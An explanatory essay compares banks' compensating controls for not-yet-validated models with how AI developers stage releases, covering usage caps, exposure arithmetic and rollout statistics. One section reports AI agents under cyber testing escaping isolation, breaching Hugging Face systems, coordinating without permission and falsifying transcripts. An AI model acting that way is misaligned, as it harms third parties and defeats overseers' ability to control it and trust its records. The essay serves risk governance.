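# Compensating controls for bank and AI models used before validation is complete

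## Using a model before its validation is finished

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what interest to charge and how much money to set aside for losses. Before relying on a model, a bank normally has it tested by people who did not build it, a process called validation. Sometimes a bank uses a model before validation is finished and compensates with other measures, such as capping how much lending the model may decide or having a credit officer read each file. Bank supervisors call these measures compensating controls. AI developers face a similar choice when they release a model before all its tests are finished, and several of their release practices, such as opening a model to a small group of customers first, resemble what banks do.

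A compensating control reduces the risk left by a missing or incomplete safeguard, in this case incomplete validation. It limits the harm an undiscovered fault could do, but does not show whether there is a fault. A bank that lends £5 million through an untested model instead of £500 million cuts its largest possible loss by a factor of 100, but setting that limit gives it no new information about the model's accuracy.

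### What a bank model is and what validators check

The definitions in general use come from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A simple example is a credit scorecard, which uses a formula to weigh an applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimate the probability that the applicant will default within, say, a year.

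The same guidance defines validation as verifying that a model performs as expected, in line with its design and business use. Validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the outcome. The OCC accepted that developers and users are sometimes best placed to run a particular test, provided that an independent party critically reviews the work and does some testing of its own. A test that only the developers have seen is therefore still incomplete.

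The guidance divides validation into three elements, the first of which is conceptual soundness. Validators read the evidence behind the design, question the assumptions and the choice of variables, check that the data represent the bank's customers, and test whether small changes to the inputs cause large changes in the output. They can do nearly all of this before the bank uses the model to make decisions.

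Ongoing monitoring begins only when the model goes into production. Staff check that the data feeds and the code work as designed, compare the model's output with that of another model or an outside source (benchmarking), and track how often users override it. Frequent overrides often mean the model needs rebuilding.

The remaining element, outcomes analysis, compares the model's estimates with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model and covers the same length of time as the forecast. A scorecard that predicts default over twelve months, for example, needs twelve months of outcomes. For models with long horizons, the OCC recommended early-warning measures soon after launch, such as missed first payments on loans, but not as a substitute for back-testing.

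No bank, therefore, fully completes validation before first use. It can complete the part that its own policy requires beforehand, and the OCC asked only that the rigour of this part match the risk of using the model. The validation gap consists of the required tests that nobody has run, or that nobody independent has reviewed, when the model goes live. An approver told that validation is "80% done" learns very little, because the missing 20% may be a formality or the only comparison with real defaults.

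### Why use begins first

One reason to use a model before its validation is finished is urgency. A sudden rise in interest rates may make a bank's existing model useless within weeks, while a proper review of its replacement takes three months. The bank can then keep using a model it knows is wrong, stop lending, or use the new model early. All three options carry risk, so early use is justified only if the other two are worse.

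The other common reason is lack of data, which most affects new products and old models applied to new customers. Suppose a bank lends to 100 small firms in a market it has just entered. Its model predicts that 2% will default, and the true rate is 4%. The bank should expect four defaults, but if defaults are independent, it has a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer and concluding that the model was accurate or even cautious. With 1,000 loans, the same error would be very hard to miss, because the chance of seeing 20 or fewer defaults when 40 are expected is below one in a thousand.

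If validation is unfinished because the bank needed the model urgently, more validators or a few more weeks would be enough to complete it. They would help little if data is missing, because the outcomes do not exist yet, and some never will unless the bank starts lending. Using the model early is then partly a way to finish validating it. This is a reasonable argument for a small pilot, but not for making more loans than the bank needs to detect the error it fears.

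### What the rules allow

In the 2011 guidance, the OCC told banks what to do when scarce data or other limitations made it infeasible to carry out necessary validation before using a model. The bank should document this, report it to the model's users and senior management, and mitigate the uncertainty through "other compensating controls", which the passage does not list. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives examples of how senior management can respond to a model's limitations: adjust its output, restrict its use, or rely on other models or approaches.

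The 2011 text also includes duties that create a record for anyone checking the decision. The bank's inventory of models should show restrictions on use, exceptions to policy and the dates of planned validation. Internal audit should test whether the controls on a model properly account for weaknesses in its validation. Risk-control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedure, subject to deadlines and limits on use.

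On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation still generally comes before first use, but circumstances such as an urgent business need may make earlier use necessary. Sound practice then means giving more weight to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, informing the relevant people of those limitations, and choosing appropriate controls. The two controls the agencies name are limits on use and closer monitoring. The passage keeps the idea of compensating controls but does not use the term.

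The force of the text has changed more. The agencies state that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A supervisor could therefore still act against a bank that suffered heavy losses from using an untested model, but it would have to show that the practice was unsafe, not just that a control was missing. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

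The US supervisory guidance excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because, the agencies say, both are novel and changing fast. It still covers other AI models, so a bank that scores loan applicants with a neural network can consult it on using the model before validation. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files has no such guidance and must work out suitable controls from its own risk-management practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that rescinded the 2011 text, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

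British supervisors ask for more. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) is a supervisory statement, in effect since May 2024, for UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the arm of the Bank of England that supervises them. The statement's treatment of early use turns on the word exception, which in general means an approved, temporary use of a model outside the normal rules. Principle 5.3 of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, the text of the statement, comes with a footnote that counts four situations as exceptions:

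- use of a model that the proper body has not approved, or that nobody has validated for the purpose;
- use outside the model's intended purpose;
- continued use of a model that persistently breaches its performance measures;
- back-testing results that do not match actual outcomes.

The PRA expects a bank to decide in advance which exceptions it would allow for its material models, and to have formally approved procedures for escalating them. An exception for model use should be temporary. The bank should apply a post-model adjustment, which is a correction made to the output outside the model, and report the exception to senior management and the other people concerned, who must support it. The adjustment is hard to size when nobody has yet measured the weakness it is meant to correct. The PRA also lists heightened review, more frequent monitoring and the use of alternative models, but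 for models that perform badly. A bank can apply these controls to an unvalidated model too, and most of them suit one better than an adjustment does.

In August 2026 the rulebook page for the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* carried a notice that the statement had been updated and that the revised version was not yet in the rulebook, so anyone who relies on the wording should check the Bank of England's current text. One known change, shown in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), amends a single introductory paragraph on firms that newly receive permission to use their own capital models. It does not change the principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes the amendment as a clarification of existing policy.

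The rulebook of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates sets out a minimum model life cycle, with validation before implementation and again after a period of use and monitoring. The bank's *Model Management Standards* (2022) require the first validation to be independent. Validators must establish that the model is fit for purpose and gives reasonable results, and must assess its accuracy, stability and sensitivity, with a comprehensive review for the most important models. Implementation may follow only once the model is "fully approved".

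Even this stricter system allows for missing data. If validators lack the figures for a quantitative validation, they should report the validation as incomplete to the bank's Model Oversight Committee, which then decides whether to use the partly validated model given the uncertainty. A purely qualitative review does not count as complete. The Central Bank also says that where the available data do not represent what a bank wants to model, development should stop and the bank should hold a conservative buffer until it can build a sound model. American and British banks might consider this option more often.

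Canada's rules are newer. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises the country's banks, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, whereas the US agencies have left out the newest of these methods.

### What corresponds to validation for a frontier AI model

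These rules apply to banks, including those that buy AI models from developers, but not to AI developers as such. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, still go through tests before release that serve a similar purpose. Some tests measure capabilities, including dangerous ones such as finding and exploiting software flaws or giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Others measure safeguards, the trained refusals and filters meant to stop harmful use, usually by having skilled people try to get past them. Others examine behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its users, exceeds its instructions or acts differently when it detects a test. A government institute or private evaluator may also run separate tests or review the developer's evidence.

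Banks' validation methods apply unevenly to AI models. Monitoring carries over well when a developer serves a model from its own computers, because it can watch how people use it. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess. A validator can ask why a scorecard gives weight to missed payments and judge the answer, but nobody can yet examine the billions of learned numbers in a language model that way, so validators must rely much more on testing what the model does. Outcomes analysis is also harder, because a bank finds out whether a loan defaults, while a developer may never hear that somebody used its model to prepare a crime. A first month without reported misuse is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards worked.

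The intended use of a general-purpose AI model is also harder to define. Validators judge a bank model against its intended use, and the 2011 guidance singled out existing models in new applications as a case for compensating controls. People put a general-purpose model to new uses every day, most of which its developer did not choose. Some part of its validation is therefore always missing, and a useful description of the gap has to be more specific than "we have not tested everything".

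At release, validation may be incomplete in several ways. An outside evaluator may have had the model for only a few days when the planned tests needed several weeks. The evaluator may have tested a version from before the last round of training, or tested the model without the filters it will be used with. The developer may have tested conversation thoroughly but long autonomous tasks hardly at all. Or the developer may have finished every test, but no outsider has examined the results. A few weeks of outside review could provide that independent check. Missing tests of long tasks are more serious because there are no results to review yet.

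### Known danger and missing evidence

A bank or developer may restrict a model because tests have found something wrong or dangerous, or because the tests that might find such a problem are not finished. Only the second kind of restriction compensates for unfinished validation, though both can look the same to a customer.

Bank rules mostly treat unvalidated models separately from models with known faults. In 2011 the OCC said that when validation reveals significant deficiencies, a bank should forbid use of the model or permit it "only under very tight constraints" until it resolves them, and should reject the model if they are too severe to fix. The same paragraph is less strict about missing validation. The validation section of the 2026 guidance has no equivalent sentence on deficiencies. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority covers known faults in a separate principle, 5.2, under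 which banks should consider strict controls, or a ban on particular uses, when validators find significant deficiencies or when tests show that a serious breach of performance standards has happened or is likely. But its category of exceptions includes both unvalidated models and models that have visibly failed, so a board that receives only a count of exceptions cannot tell how many models are in each group.

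Suppose a bank plans to lend £20 million to self-employed customers and loses half of every loan that defaults. If its model predicts a default rate of 5% and validators find that the true rate is 8%, the bank can estimate the unforeseen loss at £300,000 and set a control to match. If the data contained no self-employed borrowers, the bank can't make that estimate. A true rate of 15% would bring the unforeseen loss to £1 million, though the 15% is itself a guess. The bank might refuse self-employed applicants in either case, but without an estimate it has to choose how large an error to protect itself against, and someone senior should be responsible for that choice.

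The same holds for AI. One developer finds that its model is very good at breaking into computer systems, and offers it only to security companies it has vetted. Another restricts its model to the same companies because an outside team needs three more weeks to test for that ability. The second developer would have no reason to keep its restriction if the tests found no such ability. The first would need better safeguards, or a reason to think that defenders had caught up, because further testing will not remove the ability. A restricted launch is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a developer is compensating for missing tests, since the developer may have finished its tests and restricted the model because of the results.

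Many restrictions will rest on both missing evidence and a known danger, because early tests often hint at a danger without settling it. The approver should then record the two grounds separately and note which part of the restriction rests on each. Otherwise, someone may lift a limit when testing ends even though the known danger still justifies it, or a limit meant to last three weeks may stay for years because nobody remembers which test it depended on. A later reviewer can sort most cases by asking what would allow the control to be lifted. If a satisfactory test result would be enough, the control compensates for missing evidence. If the developer would first have to change the model or its safeguards, the control addresses a known danger, and completing the validation does not justify removing it.

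## Deciding whether controls can stand in for the missing tests

An approver considering early use should first write down what validation is missing, because a control can make up for a missing test only if someone has said what fault the test would look for. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which sets security rules for businesses that handle card data, includes a worksheet with a similar purpose for any business that cannot meet one of the rules. The business records what prevents it from complying, the purpose of the original control, the added risk of going without it, the replacement control, and how it tested the replacement and will keep it working.

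A gap statement for a model should also name the exact version and list each missing test and the date its result is due. A bank that has just started lending to small firms might write in one entry that nobody has compared the model's forecasts with actual defaults, that the first loans will be a year old next June, and that the costliest error would be to forecast too few defaults. An approver can see from that entry what the control must protect against.

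Approvers can easily overlook the worksheet's question about testing the replacement control. If a lending limit is written in a policy memo but not built into the loan system, staff may exceed it without noticing, so someone should try to exceed it before launch.

### Four factors in expected harm

A rough formula helps to show what each control can do:

expected harm = exposure × chance of failure × harm per failure × share of failures not caught

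Suppose a bank lends $200 million a month through a new model. The model predicts that 4% of this lending will default, but 8% will. The bank loses 60% of every defaulted loan, so it has planned to lose $4.8 million on each month's lending and will lose another $4.8 million. In the formula, exposure is $200 million, the chance of failure is the unexpected 4%, harm per failure is 60 cents on the dollar, and the share not caught is 100% because nobody checks the model's decisions.

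If the bank caps lending through the model at $20 million a month, the excess loss falls to $0.48 million. If credit officers reread every file and turn away a quarter of the unexpected defaulters, the excess loss would be $3.6 million without the cap, or $0.36 million with it. Taking collateral that halves the loss on each default would halve any of these losses.

Because defaults take months to appear, the losses build up before anyone sees them. If the bank takes six months to discover the error, it will have committed itself to $28.8 million of excess losses, or $2.88 million under the cap.

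In the example, the model is wrong, but the approver does not know that. An approver who thought there was a one-in-four chance of this error would put the expected excess at $1.2 million a month, but that probability is a guess that the missing tests would have improved. The cap cuts the loss by 90% whether or not the guess is accurate, which is the main reason to limit exposure when validation is incomplete.

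The 90% figure depends on the capped loans being similar to the rest. If staff send their most difficult applicants to the new model and 15% of that lending defaults, the excess loss on $20 million is $1.32 million, nearly three times the expected amount.

The table shows the factor that each control mainly reduces. Several controls affect more than one.

| Bank control | Closest AI practice | Main factor reduced |
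|---|---|---|
| Usage cap | Ceiling on total requests, staged rollout | Exposure |
| Limit per borrower | Rate limit per account | Harm per failure |
| Restricted portfolio | Access tiers, restricted customer groups, blocked uses | Chance of failure |
| Overlay | Stricter safeguards than the test results alone would justify | Chance of failure |
| Heightened review | Monitoring and human checks | Share not caught |

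### The payment-card test

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, has had to decide when one safeguard may replace another. A business may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint stops it from meeting the requirement as written. Under version 4.0.1 of the standard, dated June 2024, the control must then:

- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement;
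- give a similar level of defence against the same risk;
- go beyond what the standard already requires;
- address the additional risk of not meeting the requirement;
- work now and in the future, since it cannot make up for a requirement the business missed in the past.

The Council illustrates these criteria with administrators' passwords, which a business must encrypt when it sends them over a network. A business that does not encrypt them cannot compensate by requiring complex passwords or by locking accounts after repeated wrong guesses. A thief who intercepts an unencrypted password can read it however complex it is, and the standard already requires both measures. Banks and AI developers can also make the mistake of counting controls they already use. A bank that monitors all its models monthly adds nothing by promising to monitor an unvalidated one monthly, and a developer that puts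 the same filter on every model cannot count that filter as compensation for tests it skipped on its newest model.

The Council also gives an example of a combination of controls that could work. If a company knows of a flaw in its software but the supplier has not yet released a fix, it can isolate the part of the network that runs the software, let only the necessary devices connect to it and monitor all traffic to it. These measures restrict who can reach the flaw and help the company notice an attack.

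The need for a legitimate constraint rules out some early releases before anyone discusses controls. *All About INFI*, a set of slides by O'Connor and Bloomfield for compliance assessors, excludes poor planning and business convenience to please customers as reasons for a compensating control. A bank whose old model stopped working after a sudden rise in interest rates would probably pass this test. An AI developer would fail it for poor planning if it announced a launch date before asking its outside evaluators how long they needed.

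The ban on covering past failures matters for models already in use. If a bank finds it has used an unvalidated scorecard for two quarters, it can restrict the scorecard today, but it still has to examine the loans it has already made. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* describes the ban as a clarification of what the Council had always intended. To protect independence, the Council also bars assessors from assessing controls they helped to design or implement, according to its *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*.

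The criterion of "similar level of defence" is harder to apply to models. A cap gives no information about a model's accuracy and can only provide similar protection against a large loss, so the approver needs to know how large a loss the bank would tolerate from a validated model. If the bank would tolerate $0.5 million a month, the $20 million cap in the lending example is tight enough, but a $50 million cap, which would allow an excess loss of $1.2 million, is too loose.

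### Four questions for the approver

Once the approver has accepted the reason for early use, four questions test whether controls can compensate for the gap.

**Can exposure be bounded?** The bank or developer needs a quantity that it can count and limit, and that rises and falls with the possible harm. The amount lent usually meets this test. The Federal Reserve gives portfolio size as an example measure of a model's exposure. The number of customers is a poorer measure for an AI model, because one customer may send millions of requests, or may need only one answer to do serious damage.

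**Will failures be detected in time?** The approver should compare how long a failure would take to detect with how long the harm would take to become too large or permanent. In the lending example, missed first payments may reveal the error after three months. By then the bank would have lent $60 million under the cap and committed itself to $1.44 million of excess losses. Customers of an AI coding assistant will report broken code within hours. If a model helps someone prepare a biological weapon, its developer may learn of it only after an attack, or never.

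**Can use be stopped?** A bank can stop making new loans within a day, though it must keep the loans it has already made. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Customers may depend on either model by then, so the approver should ask what those customers would use instead. A bank with no other way to assess applicants will be slow to turn off a model it suspects is wrong.

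**Does the control depend on the property that is untested?** Suppose the bank limits expected losses instead of lending, and uses the new model to calculate them. A limit of $0.48 million allows $20 million of lending if the model predicts 4% defaults. If the model wrongly predicts 2%, the same limit allows $40 million, so the more the model underestimates defaults, the more the bank can lend. JPMorgan had this problem in 2012, when it used a flawed new model to measure a trading unit's risk against a limit. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake by relying on a model's trained refusals when the missing tests are the ones that would show whether those refusals work.

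If exposure has no limit, or nobody can stop the model's use, controls cannot replace a test that might reveal serious harm, and that test has to come before the model is used. If monitoring would not detect a failure in time to act on it, the approver should set the exposure limit as though the failure will continue for the whole period of early use. Any control that depends on the untested property should be replaced by one that does not.

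### Controls that fail together

Combining several controls is sensible, but approvers often then multiply the controls' miss rates, which can badly understate how many failures will get through. Suppose three controls each catch 90% of failures. If their misses are unrelated, only one failure in 1,000 will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of what each control misses is the same 5% of failures, which none of the three can detect, slightly more than 5% will get through, about 50 times as many. In the uncapped lending example, the excess loss would be about $240,000 a month instead of $4,800.

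Controls often share weaknesses because people build them from the same data or models. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that rely on common assumptions, data or methods, since one fault may affect them all. A bank might check its new scorecard against an older model and add an overlay based on past losses. If all three draw on loans from years when few borrowers defaulted, all three will underestimate defaults in a recession. A credit officer who sees the model's score before reading the file may also lean towards that score. In an AI system, an input filter and a misuse monitor built from the same language model may miss the same disguised request, and an attacker who finds such a disguise will keep using it.

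An approver can look for shared weaknesses by listing what must be true for each control to work and examining any condition that appears more than once. A better check is to plant known failures, such as fictitious loan files or disguised harmful requests, run them through all the controls together and count how many get past every one. With 1,000 planted failures, the difference between one miss and 50 would be obvious. The result applies only to the kinds of failure that the testers planted.

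### Who bears the loss, and how large it can be

Bank practice is a weaker guide when the harm falls on people outside the organisation using the model. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and in the lending example the bank bears most of these, because it covers the excess defaults from its profits and capital. Some harm reaches outsiders, including borrowers who take on loans they cannot repay, but the bank usually has a strong financial reason to make the right decision about early use.

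An AI developer may have a much weaker incentive than a bank to prevent losses from an early release. If a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, who did not agree to the release and receive none of the income from it. The developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but it will rarely have to cover all of the losses. The developer's approver should count outsiders' losses in full, whether or not the developer would have to pay them, and someone who does not depend on the launch should check the estimate.

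The size of a single failure matters too. Loan losses are mostly small and numerous, and a bank cannot lose more on a loan than it lent plus the interest and costs. A model that loses $4.8 million every month has the same expected harm as one with a one-in-1,000 chance each month of causing $4.8 billion of damage. A large bank can absorb the regular loss and correct the model, but the rare event could cause more damage than the developer is able to pay for.

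Expected harm alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to release an AI model. The approver should also write down the worst single failure that is reasonably possible, who would suffer it and whether any control limits its size. A cap on requests may do little, since even a small share of a very large volume can include the request that causes that failure.

### Published weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement. Publishing the weights removes most of the controls discussed so far, as happened with the release of Mistral Large 4.

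Mistral, a French developer, opened Large 4 to customers on 6 October 2026 as a preview through its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Mistral planned to release the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*) and published them two days after that date (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

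During the preview, Mistral could limit requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once it had published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy that Mistral could not observe or switch off. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which are expensive for an individual but which many organisations can afford.

news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the licence permits commercial use and further training, but that offering the model to others as a service requires a separate licence. These terms give Mistral some legal control over companies that respect contracts, but little over criminals. Mistral also offers a specialised variant to selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, while conceding that the model could make real attacks easier. Restricting the variant does not limit use of the general weights.

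The remaining safeguard is the model's own training. Mistral reports that the published model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average across three sets of test prompts, the highest rate it measured among open models. The model therefore failed to refuse about 34 in every 1,000 requests, and a user running a private copy can keep rephrasing a request that is refused. The user can also retrain the model, which can weaken its refusals. A developer that has not tested how well its safeguards withstand retraining cannot rely on them to compensate for other missing tests.

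The preview is also less useful as evidence than it may appear, because Mistral kept training the model while customers used it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on programming tasks in a command-line terminal, its score rose from 28% in the preview to 41% in the published version. An evaluator who measured dangerous capabilities during the preview would have tested a weaker model than the one now available for download.

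The Mistral case shows how little a developer could do after publishing weights with tests unfinished, though it does not show that Mistral did this. Supporters of open publication can fairly reply that it lets many more outsiders examine a model, and that some will find faults the developer missed. Their findings can improve the next version, but they cannot remove a fault from copies that people already have. A developer of an open-weight model should stop changing it, finish the tests that could reveal serious harm, and then publish the version it tested.

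### Harm before release

Limits on customers also can't prevent harm that a model causes before it has customers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, was also involved. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

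The agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also damaged the security of OpenAI's research systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

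A useful measure of the research model's exposure would have counted the agents running, how long they ran and the systems they could reach. Counting only customers would have put the exposure at zero. The testing itself created the exposure, so finishing validation before release would not have prevented the harm.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected internal service offline and made changes. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the breach began. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another copy running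 and shut it down on 29 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure was visible in time to at least some staff. An approver who asks whether a failure will show in time therefore also needs to ask who will see it and whether that person has the authority to stop the model.

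In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally uses in its products could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from tests that OpenAI designed itself after it knew what had happened, so they are weaker evidence than success against an unfamiliar incident. Still, they suggest that controls on what a model can do and access can work where limits on customers cannot.

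The incident also shows a shared weakness. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A reviewer who relied solely on those transcripts would have trusted a record that the agents under test could alter. OpenAI concluded more broadly that each security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls.

METR's investigation was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they called the agents often unreliable. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so the account of the alerts and the shutdown comes from OpenAI itself.

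Other developers face the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Anthropic has since acknowledged in a statement to Axios, relayed by Business Today, that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. A developer therefore needs a gap statement and an approval before it first connects a new model to tools or a network, even if it never plans to sell access to the model.

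## Limiting how much the model is used

Once an approver accepts controls in place of the missing tests, they must decide how much the model may be used. Banks can set a usage cap, a limit on the total decisions, money or requests that a model may handle. The approver has to choose what the cap counts, how high it is and who enforces it.

### What a bank can cap

A bank can limit its use of an unvalidated credit model by capping the amount it lends through the model. It should cap the total outstanding as well as new loans each month, because loans accumulate. A bank that lends $20 million a month will have lent $240 million after a year, when only its earliest loans are old enough to show a full year of outcomes.

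For a model that values trades, the bank can cap the size of the position the model is used to value. If the bank holds $50 million of contracts that the model overvalues by 4%, it has a hidden loss of $2 million. A $5 million limit would reduce the loss to $200,000.

A cap on the number of decisions suits models whose mistakes all cost about the same, such as one that checks identity documents for new accounts. It is a poor fit for lending, because even a cap of 500 decisions could allow a few very large loans.

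A bank can also send a fixed share of applications, say 10%, to the new model and the rest to the old one. If it picks that 10% at random, staff cannot steer difficult applicants towards the new model, and the bank gets a fair comparison between the two models. But if applications double, so does the number the untested model decides, so the bank also needs a fixed limit on that number.

JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Form 10-K*, the bank's annual report to US securities regulators, describes a policy that provides for such limits. An independent group in the bank normally reviews and approves new models before anyone uses them. When an exception is made, the group may require the model's users to reduce the risk in the meantime, for example through "limitation of trading activity". The policy statement does not show how tight these limits are or how well they have worked.

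European rules on algorithmic trading, in which software places orders automatically, are more specific. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), an investment firm must set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. The limits cover the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions built up and the number of markets used. According to the introduction to the rules, the limits should be cautious and monitoring should be closer, even if the algorithm has already worked well in another market. UK law carried over the same list, as *Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2020) shows.

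The firm must set these limits as well as test the algorithm away from live trading. A firm that had skipped some of those tests could not offer the standard limits as compensation under the payment-card criteria, because it has to set them anyway, so it would need tighter limits.

### Who checks the cap

People who use a model often benefit from using it more, so someone else should set and monitor the cap. JPMorgan Chase's *Regulatory Capital Disclosures* for the end of 2013 describe a market risk function that is independent of the trading businesses and reports to the chief risk officer. It defines, approves and monitors those businesses' limits.

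The European Commission also requires firms to build limits into their trading systems. The system must count every order against the limits immediately and block any order that would breach the firm's risk thresholds. It must also count how many times a trading strategy has run and, after a preset number, switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

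An auditor checking an interim cap can ask for the records such a system keeps of daily volume, blocked transactions and every override. Frequent overrides mean that the real cap is higher than the approved one. This work fits the role described for internal audit in the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, which is to evaluate whether the bank carries out its policies, generally without repeating the validation.

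An AI developer needs the same separation. If the product team can raise a usage limit by editing a settings file, the limit depends on that team holding back during a busy launch. For agents, the limit should count actions or running time, because one request may start hours of work.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a model to a growing share of users and decides whether to proceed before each increase. The share of users is only a rough measure of exposure, because the first people to try a model may also use it most. If the first 1% of users send 10% of the expected requests, the share of users understates exposure by a factor of ten. The developer can avoid this problem by capping total daily requests and raising the cap at each stage.

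The best-known early example is OpenAI's 2019 release of its language model GPT-2, though OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by number of users. Citing the risk of misuse, it published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But OpenAI published the weights each time, so, like Mistral with Large 4, it could not cap the use of any version or withdraw it.

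### What a clean record can prove

The size of each stage should depend on what the evidence so far can rule out. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. This approximation is called the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

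A hypothetical developer expects 100 million requests a day and has run 30,000 tests without a failure, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day at full scale. With a cap of 100,000 requests a day, the same bound works out to 10 failures a day.

Suppose the developer keeps that cap for 30 days, reviews every answer and finds no failures. Those 3 million clean requests lower the bound on the failure rate to 1 in a million, which still allows 100 failures a day at full scale. To lower that to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean requests, which would take more than eight years at the cap.

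The developer therefore has to raise the volume in steps. If it will accept a bound of 10 failures a day, it can go from 100,000 requests a day to 10 million after the first 30 days. Thirty days without a failure at the higher volume then provide the other 300 million requests.

| Stage | Clean trials so far | Upper bound on failure rate | Requests a day | Failures a day the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
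| Days 1–30 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Days 31–60 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| From day 61 | 303 million | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 1 |

With two steps, a developer reaches full scale in 60 days instead of 3,000. A more cautious developer could add a stage at 1 million requests a day. Reaching full scale would then take 90 days, but after the first month the upper bound on failures would stay at or below about one a day.

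Each stage can reveal failures that were too rare to show up in the one before. If one request in 10 million fails, the developer has a 74% chance of seeing no failure in the first 30 days, but should see about one a day at 10 million requests a day. If one request in 10,000 fails, the developer will almost certainly see a failure on the first day, after about 10 have occurred instead of 10,000.

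These figures assume that the developer reviews every answer and recognises every failure. At one minute per answer, reviewing 100,000 answers a day would take about 210 people working eight-hour days, and reviewing 10 million would take about 21,000. The developer will have to use automated review, which misses some failures, or check a sample. If it checks a random 1% of answers during the first 30 days, it will have 30,000 reviewed answers, which is no more than it had from its tests before launch and too few to justify a hundredfold increase in use.

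A failure does not always have to stop the rollout. One failure in 3 million requests puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.6 in a million, which may be acceptable if the failure is a wrong answer about opening hours. But if the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the count strictly has to start again, because the earlier clean requests are evidence about a different model.

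Banks have to wait longer between steps because they can't count a loan as a trial without failure until the borrower has had time to default. Some defaults are also normal, so a bank will usually have to compare the actual number with the number the model predicted.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble later use. Early users may differ from later ones, in which case even a long record without failures is weak evidence of how the model will perform in the wider release.

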